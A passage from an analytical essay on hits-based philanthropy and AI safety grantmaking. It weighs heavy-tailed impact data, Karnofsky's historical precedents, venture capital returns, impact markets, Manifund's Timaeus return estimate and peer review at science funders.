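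If ten equal grants kept an organisation going and it then did something extraordinary, one could count that as one hit or ten. And if a funder gives its favourite projects the largest grants, a few grants may account for most of the impact merely because they account for most of the spending. Comparing impact per dollar removes this effect, but few people who talk about "hits" do this.

### Errors that look like hits

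Measurement error makes any set of estimates look more spread out than the truth. If the errors are independent of the true values, then in logarithms

σ²(observed) = σ²(true) + σ²(error)

Suppose true impact has σ = 1, so that the top tenth of projects holds 39% of the total, and estimation errors have σ = 1.5. The estimates then have σ of about 1.8, and their top tenth appears to hold 70%. Much of the apparent concentration comes from overestimates, and the projects ranked highest are the most likely to have been overestimated.

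Errors of this size are plausible even in global health. 80,000 Hours cites Eva Vivalt's finding that a typical study's result differs by almost 100% from the average of earlier, similar studies. The World Bank compendium estimated that insecticide-treated nets averted 90 DALYs per $1,000, 15 times GiveWell's 2022 estimate of about 6. Part of the drop came from using up the best opportunities, but 80,000 Hours attributes most of it to errors in the original figure. Six is barely above the old median of 5, but nobody knows how far the median would fall under the same scrutiny.

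After allowing for such problems, 80,000 Hours guesses that the best 2.5% of measurable interventions are 3 to 10 times as cost-effective as the mean, instead of 8 to 20 times. It then widens the gap by a factor of 2 to 10 to include work that trials rarely cover, such as research and lobbying. Hits-based funders mostly support such work, and this part of the estimate is based on impressions rather than a dataset.

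### What a funder could have foreseen

All these figures describe outcomes after the results are in. The spread in expected value beforehand may be far smaller. 80,000 Hours gives the example of 1,000 people who each buy a lottery ticket. The tickets are all worth the same until the draw, when one becomes worth a fortune and the rest become worthless.

Funders can probably predict the impact of grants to some extent, but not perfectly. If impact is lognormal with σ = 2 and the funder's forecasts are also lognormal, the tenth of grants with the highest forecasts will on average produce Φ(2ρ − 1.28) of the total impact, where ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of forecast and impact. That share is 76% with perfect forecasts and 10% with no foresight. With a correlation of 0.5, which would be respectable for unproven research, it is 39%.

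Hits-based giving can work even if funders are poor at predicting which grants will succeed, as long as the average long shot is good enough, because a funder who backs every long shot also backs the successful ones. But that funder has little reason to spend heavily on choosing between grants, or to put most of its money into a few favourites. Those practices make sense only if the funder can predict much of the difference in impact between grants.

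Daniel and Todd found the clearest evidence that performance can be predicted in the sciences. Past citations predict future citations and prizes in a range of disciplines, and International Mathematical Olympiad scores predict them in mathematics. The review left Daniel and Todd "a little less confident" that very heavy tails are common in predictions. They still think that predicted performance is often heavy-tailed in complex work whose results can scale up, but they call this debatable. They looked at people's performance, whereas a funder also has to predict whether projects will succeed, which may depend on events that no applicant controls.

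### When the largest case is missing

The average of a heavy-tailed sample is unstable because it depends on a few cases that the sample may not include. If the impact of grants follows a Pareto distribution with a = 1.16, the top 1% of grants produce 53% of the total impact. A funder who makes 50 grants has a 61% chance of making none in that top 1%, and the average impact of its grants will then typically be less than half the true mean. If it makes exactly one, the average will typically still be only about 70% of the true mean. But it also has a 5% chance of making a grant in the top 0.1%, which would be enough to lift its average above the true mean. Two equally good funders could therefore easily have very different averages after 50 grants each.

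If a is 1 or less, the theoretical mean is infinite, and the sample average does not converge as the sample grows. Scherer and colleagues estimated that a was below 1 in the upper tails of all their datasets except the two on new drugs. Scherer and Harhoff therefore warned that results can vary substantially even with a large number of projects. A lognormal distribution, by contrast, always has a finite mean. Scherer (1996) had found in *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation* that profits looked closer to lognormal than to Pareto. Silverberg and Verspagen agree about the distribution as a whole but argue that its upper tail is heavier than a lognormal's.

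This is hard to settle because the two families look alike except in the rarest cases, which have the least data. There is a limit to how much good a grant can do, so the true mean must be finite either way. But a funder may need far more grants than it will ever make before its own average comes close to that mean.

### The gap between these data and AI safety

None of these datasets measures grants, in AI safety or any other field, so they support the second premise for AI safety only by analogy. Testing it directly would require estimating every grant's counterfactual impact, including the failures, in a common unit. DALYs allow a fair comparison between a mosquito net and an operation. The natural unit for comparing a training course with a paper on AI forecasting would be the reduction in the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody can observe.

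Funders can count citations and follow-on funding (later money from other funders) more easily than they can measure impact. But citations may vary much less between projects than impact does, as patent citations vary much less than patent returns. Follow-on funding could instead exaggerate differences in impact. If donors prefer projects that already look successful, a small early lead can grow into a large difference in budgets without a comparable difference in how much good the projects do.

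## Historical successes cited as precedents

Karnofsky's essay for Open Philanthropy cites three historical cases as evidence that philanthropy itself produces hits: the Rockefeller Foundation's crop research, Katharine McCormick's support for the contraceptive pill, and the donors behind the American conservative legal movement. He argued that a portfolio containing one of these successes and many similar projects that failed would probably still have done very well per dollar.

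### Crop research and the Green Revolution

*Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) recounts how the Rockefeller Foundation paid for wheat breeding in Mexico from the 1940s. The breeders began with leaf rust, a disease that cuts yields, and released a resistant variety in 1948. In the mid-1950s they started work on semi-dwarf wheat, whose short, stiff stalks can hold up a heavy head of grain. Norman Borlaug, the lead scientist, took seeds to India in 1963. By 1970 farmers in Bangladesh, India, Nepal and Pakistan had planted nearly 10 million hectares of the new wheat. New rice varieties came next, from an institute in the Philippines that opened in 1960 with money from the Rockefeller and Ford foundations and national aid agencies. These varieties and the harvests that followed became known as the Green Revolution.

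Karnofsky quoted Wikipedia's line that the Green Revolution is "credited with saving over a billion people from starvation." Other popular figures vary widely. Obituaries of Norman Borlaug credited him with saving hundreds of millions of lives, while The Atlantic's *Forgotten Benefactor of Humanity* put the number at "literally millions" in its subtitle. *Norman Borlaug's Complicated Legacy*, by the historian Nick Cullather (History News Network, 2009), traces the largest claims to forecasts from the 1960s, such as Paul Ehrlich's prediction that hundreds of millions of people would starve whatever anyone did. Treating those forecasts as counts of lives saved assumes that they were right and that the new seeds prevented the famines. India and Pakistan did reap record wheat harvests in 1968, but CIA analysts thought that farmers had planted too little of the new dwarf wheat to explain them,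 and credited better weather. China's harvests had also recovered, without dwarf wheat.

These doubts concern one famous harvest, while Gollin and colleagues looked at yields up to 2010. Breeders released improved varieties of different crops in different years, so the researchers could compare the yields of crops that already had improved varieties with those of crops that did not, within the same country and year. They did this for 90 developing countries, then combined the results with the mix of crops that each country had grown beforehand to estimate the effect on whole economies. The new varieties raised food-crop yields by 44% between 1965 and 2010.

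Gollin and colleagues also estimated that without the Green Revolution, income per head in the developing world would have been about half as high in 2010. They consider that scenario implausible, because companies or national institutes would probably have made the same breakthroughs eventually. They prefer to imagine a ten-year delay, which would have lowered income per head in 2010 by 17% and cost a total of $83 trillion, about a year of world output.

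The delay would also have left the developing world with 223 million more people, because the new crops reduced births by more than they reduced deaths. The billion lives therefore can't be a count of extra people alive today. But UC San Diego's *Green Revolution Saved Over 100 Million Infant Lives in Developing World* reports an estimate, from a study of more than 600,000 children in 37 countries, that by 2000 modern crops were preventing 3 to 6 million infant deaths a year. The study's total of 100 million covers only infants, but it is based on data on real children.

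The gains were uneven. Countries that grew rice and wheat benefited early, while much of Africa depended on cassava, sorghum and millet, for which improved varieties arrived in the 1980s or later. In Pakistan, according to Cullather, absentee landlords raised rents in response to the new harvests. India had to import fertiliser and fuel, which took money away from its industry. After the Indian government declared the country self-sufficient in food, a Bombay newspaper found signs of chronic malnutrition in 80% of the city's pupils. Heavy use of fertiliser and irrigation also polluted rivers and drained groundwater. Gollin and colleagues left environmental damage and direct health benefits out of their total, but they found that higher yields reduced the land under food crops. The environmental damage makes the net figure less certain, though it would have to be immense to cancel gains of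 this size.

The Rockefeller Foundation's share of the gain is harder to estimate. The estimates cover a network of research centres that many donors supported, and governments paid for much of the later work of adapting the seeds to local conditions. The United States also had its own reason to pay, since it hoped rural development would prevent revolutions in Asia and Latin America. Some of this work might therefore have gone ahead without Rockefeller, but probably later, because few developing countries had large breeding programmes before 1950.

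### The contraceptive pill

Karnofsky took his second case from Jonathan Eig's history *The Birth of the Pill*. Margaret Sanger, who had campaigned for birth control for decades, wanted a contraceptive that women could swallow, and the endocrinologist Gregory Pincus had a team that could look for one. In 1953 McCormick, a wealthy feminist who had studied biology, became their backer. *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an interview with Karnofsky, puts her cheque at $40,000, roughly half a million dollars in today's money. According to Eig, she alone funded the crucial early research. American regulators approved the pill as a contraceptive in 1960.

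In South Park Commons' *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat*, Karnofsky later described the project as "obscure research on rabbit reproductive cycles" that the government was not funding. He thought controversy over contraception had kept other funders away, which left an opening for a donor who didn't mind the controversy.

The science was further along than his description suggests. Researchers had known since the 1930s that the hormone progesterone stops rabbits from ovulating. By the early 1950s, chemists at two drug companies, Syntex and Searle, had independently made synthetic versions that worked when swallowed, and the first pill used Searle's. Without McCormick, somebody would probably still have developed the pill, though perhaps not until companies were less afraid of a boycott. Her counterfactual impact is therefore how many years earlier the pill arrived because of her. Even a small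 speedup would have benefited millions of women, which would be a very large return on what she spent.

The early work also did some harm. Pincus and his colleagues ran their first large trial in Puerto Rico. The women in it did not know the drug was experimental, and they took far higher doses than modern pills contain.

### The conservative legal movement

The third case, from *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* by the political scientist Steven Teles, concerns donors who wanted to change a legal profession they thought liberals controlled. One of the most important, the John M. Olin Foundation, gave about $370 million to law and many other conservative causes before it closed in 2005. It paid leading law schools to teach law and economics, the study of legal rules through the incentives they create. It also supported the Federalist Society, a group that conservative law students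 founded in 1982 and that grew into a national network of lawyers and judges. Karnofsky concluded from Teles's book that the donors had put a great deal of money into long-term goals without being able to predict success, and that they had profoundly changed how the profession works.

Teles also describes the failures. In the 1970s, donors set up conservative public-interest law firms around the country, but most achieved little, partly because they stayed too close to local business. Later donors learned from this and backed a different kind of firm. This case comes closest of Karnofsky's three to a hits-based portfolio, since the donors made several separate bets and some failed.

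Much of what followed also depended on voters. Republican presidents would have appointed conservative judges in any case, and business would still have wanted friendlier courts. The donors probably contributed by supplying trained lawyers and respectable arguments sooner than they would otherwise have appeared. They were also partly undoing earlier philanthropy, because the Ford Foundation had paid for many of the liberal legal groups they set out to oppose.

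Whether the legal movement counts as a success depends on one's politics. Karnofsky noted that he had chosen his examples for the magnitude of their impact, "rather than on whether the impact was positive". That concedes a lot in an argument about expected value, because a chance of great harm can cancel out a chance of great good. The movement is good evidence that donors can have very large effects, but only people who like the result can count it as evidence that such gambles are worth taking.

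### What historians found when they checked

Karnofsky's interest in history began with a casebook of 100 philanthropic successes, each described in about two pages. He looked for patterns in it, then began paying historians to find out whether philanthropy had been as important as it appeared in these short accounts. This work became Open Philanthropy's history of philanthropy project. Coefficient Giving's *History of Philanthropy* lists nine case studies commissioned from outside historians.

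People often credit the Clinton Foundation with the whole fall in the price of HIV drugs in poor countries between 2000 and 2005, from as much as $15,000 per patient per year to $140. The historian Tamara Mann Tweel, whose findings Open Philanthropy summarised in 2018, divided the fall into three stages, and the foundation's Clinton Health Access Initiative entered only in the last. Activists first shamed drug companies into offering some projects a price of about $1,000. Campaigners and generic manufacturers then brought it down to about $350. Finally, the Clinton initiative negotiated with manufacturers, pooling orders from many countries and promising larger sales, and the price dropped to $140.

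The last stage accounts for about 1% of the fall in price, measured in dollars. This understates its effect, because a health ministry with a fixed budget could treat two and a half times as many people at $140 as at $350. But the first two stages had already multiplied the number it could treat by more than forty. Karnofsky doubted that the initiative had clearly been crucial even to the last stage, though he guessed that it had sped that stage up. He still considered the overall fall in prices the kind of hit he was looking for, without being sure that any one funder or charity had been essential to it.

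From 1983, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and the Pew Memorial Trust spent $25 million on 19 local coalitions that provided health care to homeless people, and in 1987 Congress adopted the model in a national law. People had repeatedly recommended the case to GiveWell as one of philanthropy's clearest successes. The historian Benjamin Soskis agreed that the foundations had made a real difference, but found that the programme had been ready just as a separate campaign by advocates for the homeless forced Congress to act. Hassenfeld (2014), in *The First Case Study from Our History of Philanthropy Project*, remarked that the impact looked larger in the casebook than in Soskis's full study.

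Other claims held up better. According to GiveWell's *History of philanthropy case study*, Tweel found that Pew put drug supply chain safety on the legislative agenda in 2011 and built the coalition that got a law passed the following year. In *Philanthropy's role in the fight for marriage equality*, Soskis (2018) concluded that donors played a significant role in that campaign, alongside activists and changing public opinion. When several groups were each necessary, a historian can show that the funder mattered, but there is no single correct way to divide the credit. If every group claims full credit, the total adds up to far more than the good that was done.

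### Cases chosen because they succeeded

The people citing these precedents all started from successes. Coefficient Giving describes the studies it commissioned as analyses of "major philanthropic success stories", and Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that the case studies were "cherry-picked". He still found them persuasive because, with a hit as large as the Green Revolution, he said, "I could fail a lot of times" and still be pleased with the overall result.

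Karnofsky's safe grant prevents 500 deaths for $1 million. If the Green Revolution prevented 100 million infant deaths and the foundations deserve a tenth of the credit, they prevented 10 million deaths, the same number as 20,000 safe grants. A funder could therefore lose $1 million on each of 19,999 projects, find one Green Revolution, and do as well as if it had made only safe grants. This is a strong point in favour of hits-based giving, and it holds even if one is quite sceptical of the popular figures.

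The calculation assumes that the portfolio contains a hit, though. A funder starting today needs to know the chance of finding one, which can't be worked out from a list of successes. Three famous hits could be expected from 300 attempts with a success rate of 1% or from 300,000 attempts with a success rate of 0.001%, and nobody has counted the attempts. In Coefficient Giving's *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy*, Karnofsky described asking several scholars, including Teles, whether anyone had studied a large number of efforts to change policy and worked out the overall return. He concluded that no such work existed, and that the biggest claimed successes were generally the hardest to assess.

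Most projects that achieve nothing close quietly, and no one hires a historian to write about them. A few failures become well known. Vox's *The key question on the Clinton Foundation is whether it saved lives* describes the PlayPump, a merry-go-round that was supposed to pump water in African villages while children played on it. Instead, children were made to push it for hours.

Funders also can't learn which features of a project predict success without knowing about the failures. This matters for Karnofsky's decision to drop the rule of deferring to experts. Suppose that nine in ten hits looked foolish to experts at the time. If nine in ten failures did too, looking foolish would be unrelated to a project's chances, and if 99 in 100 failures did, it would be a bad sign. A funder might still need to drop the rule, since following it would mean missing most of the hits, but dropping it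 wouldn't help the funder find them.

Karnofsky sometimes stated the conclusion modestly. At an Open Philanthropy (2017) event in New York, he said that philanthropy's past successes were big enough to make the approach "at least plausible". The cases justify that claim, since they show that private donors have occasionally had effects large enough to make up for thousands of failures. They don't show how often this happens or whether anyone could have identified the successes in advance.

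### Were they long shots?

The crop research is a poor fit for Karnofsky's description of his examples as major risks on work that "there was no clear reason to expect to succeed". Breeders in rich countries had worked on wheat, rice and maize for decades, so the new centres could start from the best existing lines. Gollin and colleagues think this largely explains why those crops succeeded first, while root crops and millet needed much more preliminary research. The Mexican programme had a useful variety within a few years, long before anyone took its seeds to Asia. Its backers could expect some improvement with reasonable confidence, but they couldn't have known how far the seeds would spread.

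The Rockefeller Foundation also stayed with the programme for more than twenty years and could judge it by each harvest. That is closer to the long-term support the Howard Hughes Medical Institute gives biologists than to a series of separate gambles. The foundation's earlier campaign against hookworm in the American South, which Open Philanthropy also lists among philanthropy's successes, used surveys, treatment and public education, and nearly eradicated the disease there in ten years. Both cases are at least as good an argument for giving experts steady money to work on a problem they already know how to approach, so neither shows that a funder should accept a 90% chance of failure.

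These cases are also somewhat at odds with Karnofsky's preference for backing other people's ideas with few conditions. Open Philanthropy was surprised by how often a funder had led the creation of a successful organisation instead of funding someone else's plan.

McCormick's gift looks more like the kind of grant Karnofsky had in mind. Despite wide disapproval, she backed a small team on a project that the government would not fund. But she had supported birth control for decades and paid for the one project that might produce the contraceptive she wanted women to have, rather than funding a portfolio of long shots. Her success could reflect excellent judgment of scientists or a good deal of luck, and we can't tell which from a single bet.

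## The comparison with venture capital

Historians of philanthropy have studied a few famous successes and hardly any failures. Venture capital has records of both, covering tens of thousands of investments. In a talk published by GiveWell (2017), Karnofsky compared hits-based giving to venture capital and imagined ten big bets, of which nine "fail miserably and even comically" and one succeeds.

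### How a venture fund earns its return

A venture capital fund raises money from investors such as pension funds and endowments and buys stakes in young companies. If a company fails, the fund loses its investment. If the company does well, the fund eventually sells its stake, sometimes for hundreds of times what it paid. Sequoia Capital put $12.5 million into Google in 1999, and by 2005 that stake was worth over $4 billion.

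Three datasets show how often this happens. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (2014) covers American start-ups that raised a first early-stage round between 1985 and 2009. They had to estimate the proceeds of many sales and closures, but their result held under a wide range of assumptions. Levine's *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think* (2014) reports figures from Correlation Ventures, an investment firm that collects data on other firms' deals. Dixon's *Performance Data and the 'Babe Ruth' Effect in Venture Capital* (2015) reports figures from Horsley Bridge, which invests in hundreds of venture funds. Startup-Book's *Venture capital is not even a home run business* (2016) adds that the Horsley Bridge data cover about 7,000 investments, around half of which lost money.

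| Dataset | Lost money | Big winners | Big winners' share of proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| American start-ups, 1985–2009 | about 55% | 6% returned over 5 times the stake | about 50% |
| Correlation Ventures, 2004–2013 | 65% | 4% returned 10 times or more | nearly half (modelled) |
| Horsley Bridge, 1985–2014 | about 50% | 6% returned 10 times or more | about 60% |

The winners in the Horsley Bridge data received only 4.5% of the money invested but produced about 60% of the proceeds. If the whole portfolio doubled its money, the other investments together lost about 16%.

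Karnofsky's picture of one great success in ten is optimistic by these standards. In the Correlation data, a fund would need 25 investments on average to get one that returned ten times its stake. Levine modelled a $100 million fund with 20 investments and average results. It would turn its money into about $206 million before fees, a return of roughly 10% a year, but nearly half of the $206 million would come from such companies, of which the fund would have an average of 0.8. If each investment independently has a 4% chance of being one, 44% of funds this size will have none, and Levine calculated that a fund without one would fail to return its investors' money after fees. Correlation repeated the exercise five years later, and *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much* (Levine, 2019) reported almost the same distribution despite a long boom.

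Dixon found that the best funds lose money on more of their investments than merely good funds do, but their winners are bigger. Bad funds also lose money often, so a high failure rate doesn't identify a good investor. Not every investor needs enormous hits. One wrote in Fortune's *For startups, there's more than just hits and misses* (2010) that he had built an excellent record over 15 years from middling successes, mainly by keeping his failures to under a third of his deals.

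### Ideas that look bad

Karnofsky drew on Paul Graham's essay *Black Swan Farming* (2012). Graham co-founded Y Combinator, which funds start-ups in batches. He estimated that the companies it had backed were worth about $10 billion in total and that Dropbox and Airbnb made up three quarters of this. He concluded that an investor should consider only a start-up's chance of succeeding on a huge scale. If a winner returned 10,000 times the investment, Y Combinator could back a thousand complete failures for each winner and still end up with about ten times its money.

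Graham also argued that the best ideas look bad at first, because if they were obviously good, someone would already be working on them. This is close to Karnofsky's reason for funding ideas that most people reject. But Graham added that the vast majority of ideas that look bad are bad, so an investor still has to pick out the few good ones.

Professional investors find it very hard to predict which companies will do best. Kerr and colleagues obtained the scores that partners at one successful venture firm gave each company when they first invested, and found a correlation of 0.1 between those scores and the eventual returns. In the earlier lognormal example with σ = 2, a forecaster this weak would get about 14% of the total impact from the top-rated tenth of grants, compared with 10% from a random tenth. The scores cover only companies the firm funded, after it had rejected most applicants,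 so its partners may have been better at spotting hopeless cases than at ranking good ones. *Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) examined over 8,000 deals that another firm considered and found that the ones the firm investigated more thoroughly did better, though the relationship was noisy.

If picking winners is this hard, investing in many start-ups may work better than choosing a few. AngelList, a platform for investing in start-ups, estimated from its own data that an investor who bought a share of every early-stage deal would do better than about three quarters of venture funds.

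### Beating the alternative

A venture fund can own a very successful company and still be a worse investment than public stocks. The Kauffman Foundation, an American philanthropy that invests part of its endowment in venture capital, reviewed its own results in *We Have Met the Enemy… and He Is Us* (Mulcahy, Weeks and Bradley, 2012). It found that 62 of its 100 venture funds had failed to beat the public stock market after fees, and only 20 had beaten it by more than 3% a year. As recently as 2009, the foundation's staff had reported that its private investments ranked in the top quarter among similar investors.

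Cambridge Associates' *Index and Selected Benchmark Statistics* (2026) compares the pooled returns of 2,836 American venture funds with what the same money would have earned in public shares bought and sold on the same schedule. In the ten years to March 2026, the funds returned 16.0% a year after fees, compared with 12.0% for world shares and 17.2% for the technology-heavy Nasdaq index. Over 25 years, they returned 9.0% a year, about the same as world shares and well below the Nasdaq's 12.1%. The underlying companies may have done better than the funds. *Return to Venture Capital in the Aggregate* (Ouyang, Yu and Jagannathan, 2020) tracks all equity investments in 17,242 ventures that raised their first round between 1980 and 2006. Together, those investments earned 22% a year and beat the public markets.

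A hits-based funder can be compared with a charity that has proven results, much as a venture capital fund can be compared with the stock market. A portfolio may contain hits and still do less good than that charity would have done with the same money. Comparing speculative funders only with each other, as Kauffman's staff once did, would not reveal this.

### Small first cheques

Venture investors rarely commit all the money at once. Under staged finance, they fund enough work to answer one question, such as whether the technology functions, and then decide whether to continue. The first payment therefore produces information as well as progress.

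Kerr and colleagues give an example in which a project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. Its expected value is $100, so it loses $10 on average. Suppose the investor can first run a test that has a 10% chance of a good result. After a good result, the project has a 10% chance of success, and after a bad one it will certainly fail. The overall chance of success is still 1%, but the investor pays the $110 only after a good result, when the expected profit is 0.1 × $10,000 − $110, or $890. Since a good result occurs one time in ten, the test is worth running at any price below $89.

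The same method would make Karnofsky's long shot much cheaper. Suppose a $100,000 pilot has a 20% chance of showing that the $1 million project has a 50% chance of success, and otherwise shows that the project will fail. The funder would then spend an average of $300,000, instead of $1 million, to prevent the same expected 500 deaths.

How much staged funding helps depends on how informative the test at each stage is. Venture firms largely gave up on start-ups that generate renewable energy, because the only convincing test was an expensive full-size plant. They prefer software, where they can learn a lot from a cheap prototype. AI safety research is somewhere in between. After six months, a funder can tell whether a researcher does good work, but not whether that work will make a future AI system safer. Staging therefore helps a funder judge the first few steps a grant's success depends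 on, but helps little with the last ones.

The funder must also be willing to stop funding a project. According to Kerr and colleagues, some of the best venture firms abandon projects at especially high rates, and organisations that find stopping difficult choose less experimental projects to begin with. Venture firms often bring in a new investor at each round so that somebody with no stake in the earlier decision assesses the company. They also acquire the power to replace the company's chief executive, which goes well beyond the few conditions Karnofsky wanted to attach to grants.

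Staged funding is risky for the people doing the work, because a sound project can end if nobody pays for the next stage. A biotechnology start-up that raises a drug's chance of becoming a blockbuster from 0.1% to 5% can avoid this problem by selling the drug to a pharmaceutical company, even though the drug will probably still fail. A small AI safety project with promising early results usually has no buyer for them, and may depend on one or two large funders for its next grant.

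### Where the analogy breaks

Graham complained that he had to wait two years to learn whether he had picked a big winner. An AI safety funder may never learn this, because no market price reflects how much a project reduced the risk of catastrophe.

Successful investors also get their money back with a profit, and other people offer them more to invest. This check on investors is imperfect, since venture managers typically collect a 2% annual fee even when they lose money, and later returns may not match earlier ones. But a grantmaker's money is gone whether the grant succeeds or fails. Manifund (2026) argues that a great early donation does too little to increase the donor's influence over later giving.

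A venture investor's accounts don't include harm to other people. An investment that returns 20 times its cost covers 19 failures of the same size, because each failure loses only the money put into it. If one failed grant does as much harm as the successful grant did good, the money spent on the portfolio achieves no net good, even if all the other failures are harmless.

The two kinds of funder should also react to competition in opposite ways. Sequoia's profit on Google would have been the same even if ten other firms had been ready to take its place. A philanthropist in that position would have had almost no counterfactual impact and should have spent the money elsewhere. Investors therefore hurry into promising deals, while donors have a reason to wait and see whether someone else will pay. Manifund calls this "funder chicken". Waiting makes sense for each donor, but if they all do it,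 good projects start late or not at all.

### Selling a claim on impact

Some people have tried to create the missing price through impact markets, in which early funders receive claims on a project's future impact, much as investors receive shares. If the project turns out well, a later funder buys the claims at a price based on how much good it thinks the project did. Suppose a large foundation promises to pay $1 million for a success. An investor who sees a 20% chance of success would pay up to $200,000 for the claims today, and one who sees a 5% chance would pay up to $50,000. Investors who judge projects well would profit and have more to spend on the next ones.

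Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had each proposed ways of paying for good work after it was done. Manifund's founders set out to put the idea into practice. With the blogger Scott Alexander, who already ran a grants programme, they held a small round for forecasting projects, which they felt able to judge. They built the website in under two weeks and investors bought claims on the projects, but the founders then had nothing to do for six months while the grantees worked. By mid-2023 Manifund had turned to regranting.

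Manifund's staff had hoped that small trials would show that impact markets work. By 2026 they had concluded that the benefits did not justify the complication at a small scale, because few people can judge early projects as an investor would, and organising those people is expensive. When Manifund proposed a session on impact markets at a conference that year, nobody signed up, although some of the idea's best-known supporters were speaking there. The staff still considered impact markets the best way they knew to coordinate philanthropy on a large scale, but they thought charitable founders could get many of the same benefits by setting up ordinary companies and selling shares to early funders.

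Even in a large and busy impact market, prices would reflect only what investors expect the final buyer to pay. If that buyer judges projects badly, investors will profit by predicting its mistakes. The price also can't fall below zero. Suppose a project has even odds of doing $1 million worth of good or $2 million worth of harm, and a later funder would pay full value for the good outcome. The project's expected value is −$500,000, but investors would pay up to $500,000 for the claims because they lose no more than that if it does harm.

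### Timaeus and the 53-fold return

Manifund has also calculated what a real grant would have earned if the charity had been a start-up. Timaeus began as a six-month project on developmental interpretability, which studies how a neural network's internal structure forms during training. It received its first funding, $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors, in August 2023, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $455,000 that autumn. Coefficient Giving made grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced it was merging into Resolution, a new AI safety organisation that, according to Manifund, received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

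Manifund credited Timaeus with 20% of that grant, or $32 million, and divided this by the $599,700 that Timaeus had raised in 2023, which gives a multiple of about 53. By this calculation, the regrantors' $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on regranting in total.

Manifund called 20% conservative. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus and half from the UK's AI Security Institute, but co-founder Geoffrey Irving might deserve much of the credit. The result is proportional to the 20% guess.

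| Share credited to Timaeus | Amount credited | Multiple of 2023 funding | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $8 million | 13 | $1.9 million |
| 10% | $16 million | 27 | $3.8 million |
| 20% | $32 million | 53 | $7.6 million |
| 50% | $80 million | 133 | $19.1 million |

The claim that one regrant paid for the whole programme is true only if the share is above about 14%. Manifund also assumed that Timaeus sold the same amount of "impact equity" each year. Start-ups usually issue new shares when they raise money, which reduces the fraction that earlier investors own. If Timaeus had issued new shares equal to 20% of the organisation in each of the next three years, the early funders' return would have been about 27 times instead of 53.

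A better estimate of the share would not fix a more basic problem. When a venture firm invests $32 million, it receives shares that it expects to be worth more than that. When a foundation grants $32 million, the money is the cost of work nobody has done yet. If Resolution spent its entire grant and achieved nothing, the calculation would still give a 53-fold return. It would also rank a team that needs expensive computing above an equally useful team that can work cheaply.

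The grant does provide some information. Coefficient Giving's staff could look at three years of Timaeus's work, which the regrantors could not, and they evidently thought the combined team was worth a very large sum. But the figure reflects one funder's opinion, not competition among investors. Even in venture capital, Graham considered early fundraising a misleading measure. The share of companies in a Y Combinator batch that raised money soon afterwards did not predict whether the batch contained a big winner, and he thought that if every company in a batch raised money, Y Combinator had almost certainly been too cautious.

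Manifund picked out Timaeus after learning of the Resolution grant, and suggests Timaeus might be the best AI safety grant of 2023 by this measure. The top result from a year's grants is weak evidence about the average grant, just as Sequoia's return on Google is weak evidence about the average start-up.

The calculation also leaves out counterfactual impact. Timaeus's founder, Jesse Hoogland, says the money let the team start months earlier than it otherwise would have. Manifund argues that such a head start is valuable, citing a forecast that the leading AI company will be only three months ahead of its rivals when it automates its own research. Starting one small project three months sooner may well have been worth $143,000, though it is not the same as giving the leading company three more months to make its systems safe. The 53-fold figure doesn't measure the value of the earlier start,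 because it would have been the same if the Survival and Flourishing Fund had been ready to pay the $143,000 on the same day.

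## What science funders' experience shows about risk tolerance

Public research agencies are in some ways a better comparison for an AI safety funder than venture firms. They pay for work that nobody will buy, they never get their money back, and the results they care about can take decades to appear. They have also made many thousands of grants under written rules, which lets economists compare ways of choosing what to fund.

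Most agencies rely on peer review. Outside experts score each proposal, and the agency funds the highest-ranked ones until the money runs out. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) dates the modern American version to the 1940s, when a grant manager at the Office of Naval Research who was unsure about a proposal would mail it to a colleague and follow up with a phone call. Political pressure later shifted much of the decision-making power from agency staff to reviewers. Karnofsky wanted nearly the opposite for Open Philanthropy, where a few people would decide and outside experts would only advise.

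### What reviewers can predict

Most of the evidence on peer review comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had a budget of $32 billion in 2016. Goldstein and Kearney summarise three studies of how well its reviewers' scores predicted what a grant would produce. Li and Agha (2015) looked at nearly 30 years of the NIH's R01 research grants and found that grants with better scores produced more publications and citations. Fang and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the same data and found that this held only for the very best scores, while for most grants the score predicted little about the results. Lauer and colleagues (2015) found no relationship between scores and results at one NIH institute after adjusting for grant size.

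These studies compare only grants that the NIH funded, so they can't show how the rejected proposals would have done. Reviewers could be good at spotting hopeless proposals but poor at ranking promising ones, as the partners at the venture firm Kerr and colleagues studied may have been. The NIH studies also measure success mainly by publications and citations, not by the value of the research.

Small review panels add a lot of noise to funding decisions. At ARPA-E, a US energy research agency, an average of three reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, and the highest score was typically 1.3 points above the lowest. If reviewers judge independently, disagreement this large would account for roughly half of the variation in proposals' average scores. A proposal near the cutoff could therefore easily win or lose funding because of who reviewed it.

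### Whether panels penalise novelty

Hits-based funders worry more about bias in review panels than about noise, because a panel that marks down unusual ideas would systematically reject the ideas most likely to be hits. Boudreau and colleagues (2016), whom Goldstein and Kearney cite, found that reviewers give lower scores to more novel proposals. Other researchers have found that high-impact ideas tend to be unusually novel.

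A risk-neutral funder should object to a panel's choices only if the novel proposals, with their rare successes included, would have done more good per dollar than the ones the panel preferred. Neither finding settles whether they would have, because we can't infer how often novel proposals fail from the fact that hits tend to be novel.

ARPA-E's reviewers don't seem to have marked proposals down for being risky. Goldstein and Kearney counted the adjectives in 3,561 of their written reviews. Reviewers gave higher scores on average when they called a proposal "innovative", "unique", "risky" or "ambitious", and lower scores when they called it "impossible" or "unrealistic". Use of the word "novel" was not associated with higher or lower scores. These reviewers knew that the agency was looking for high-risk ideas, though its calls for proposals also said that the work "must be feasible". They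 may also have called a proposal innovative because they already liked it. Still, the results suggest that panels may behave differently when the funder tells them it wants risky work.

### Giving scientists more freedom

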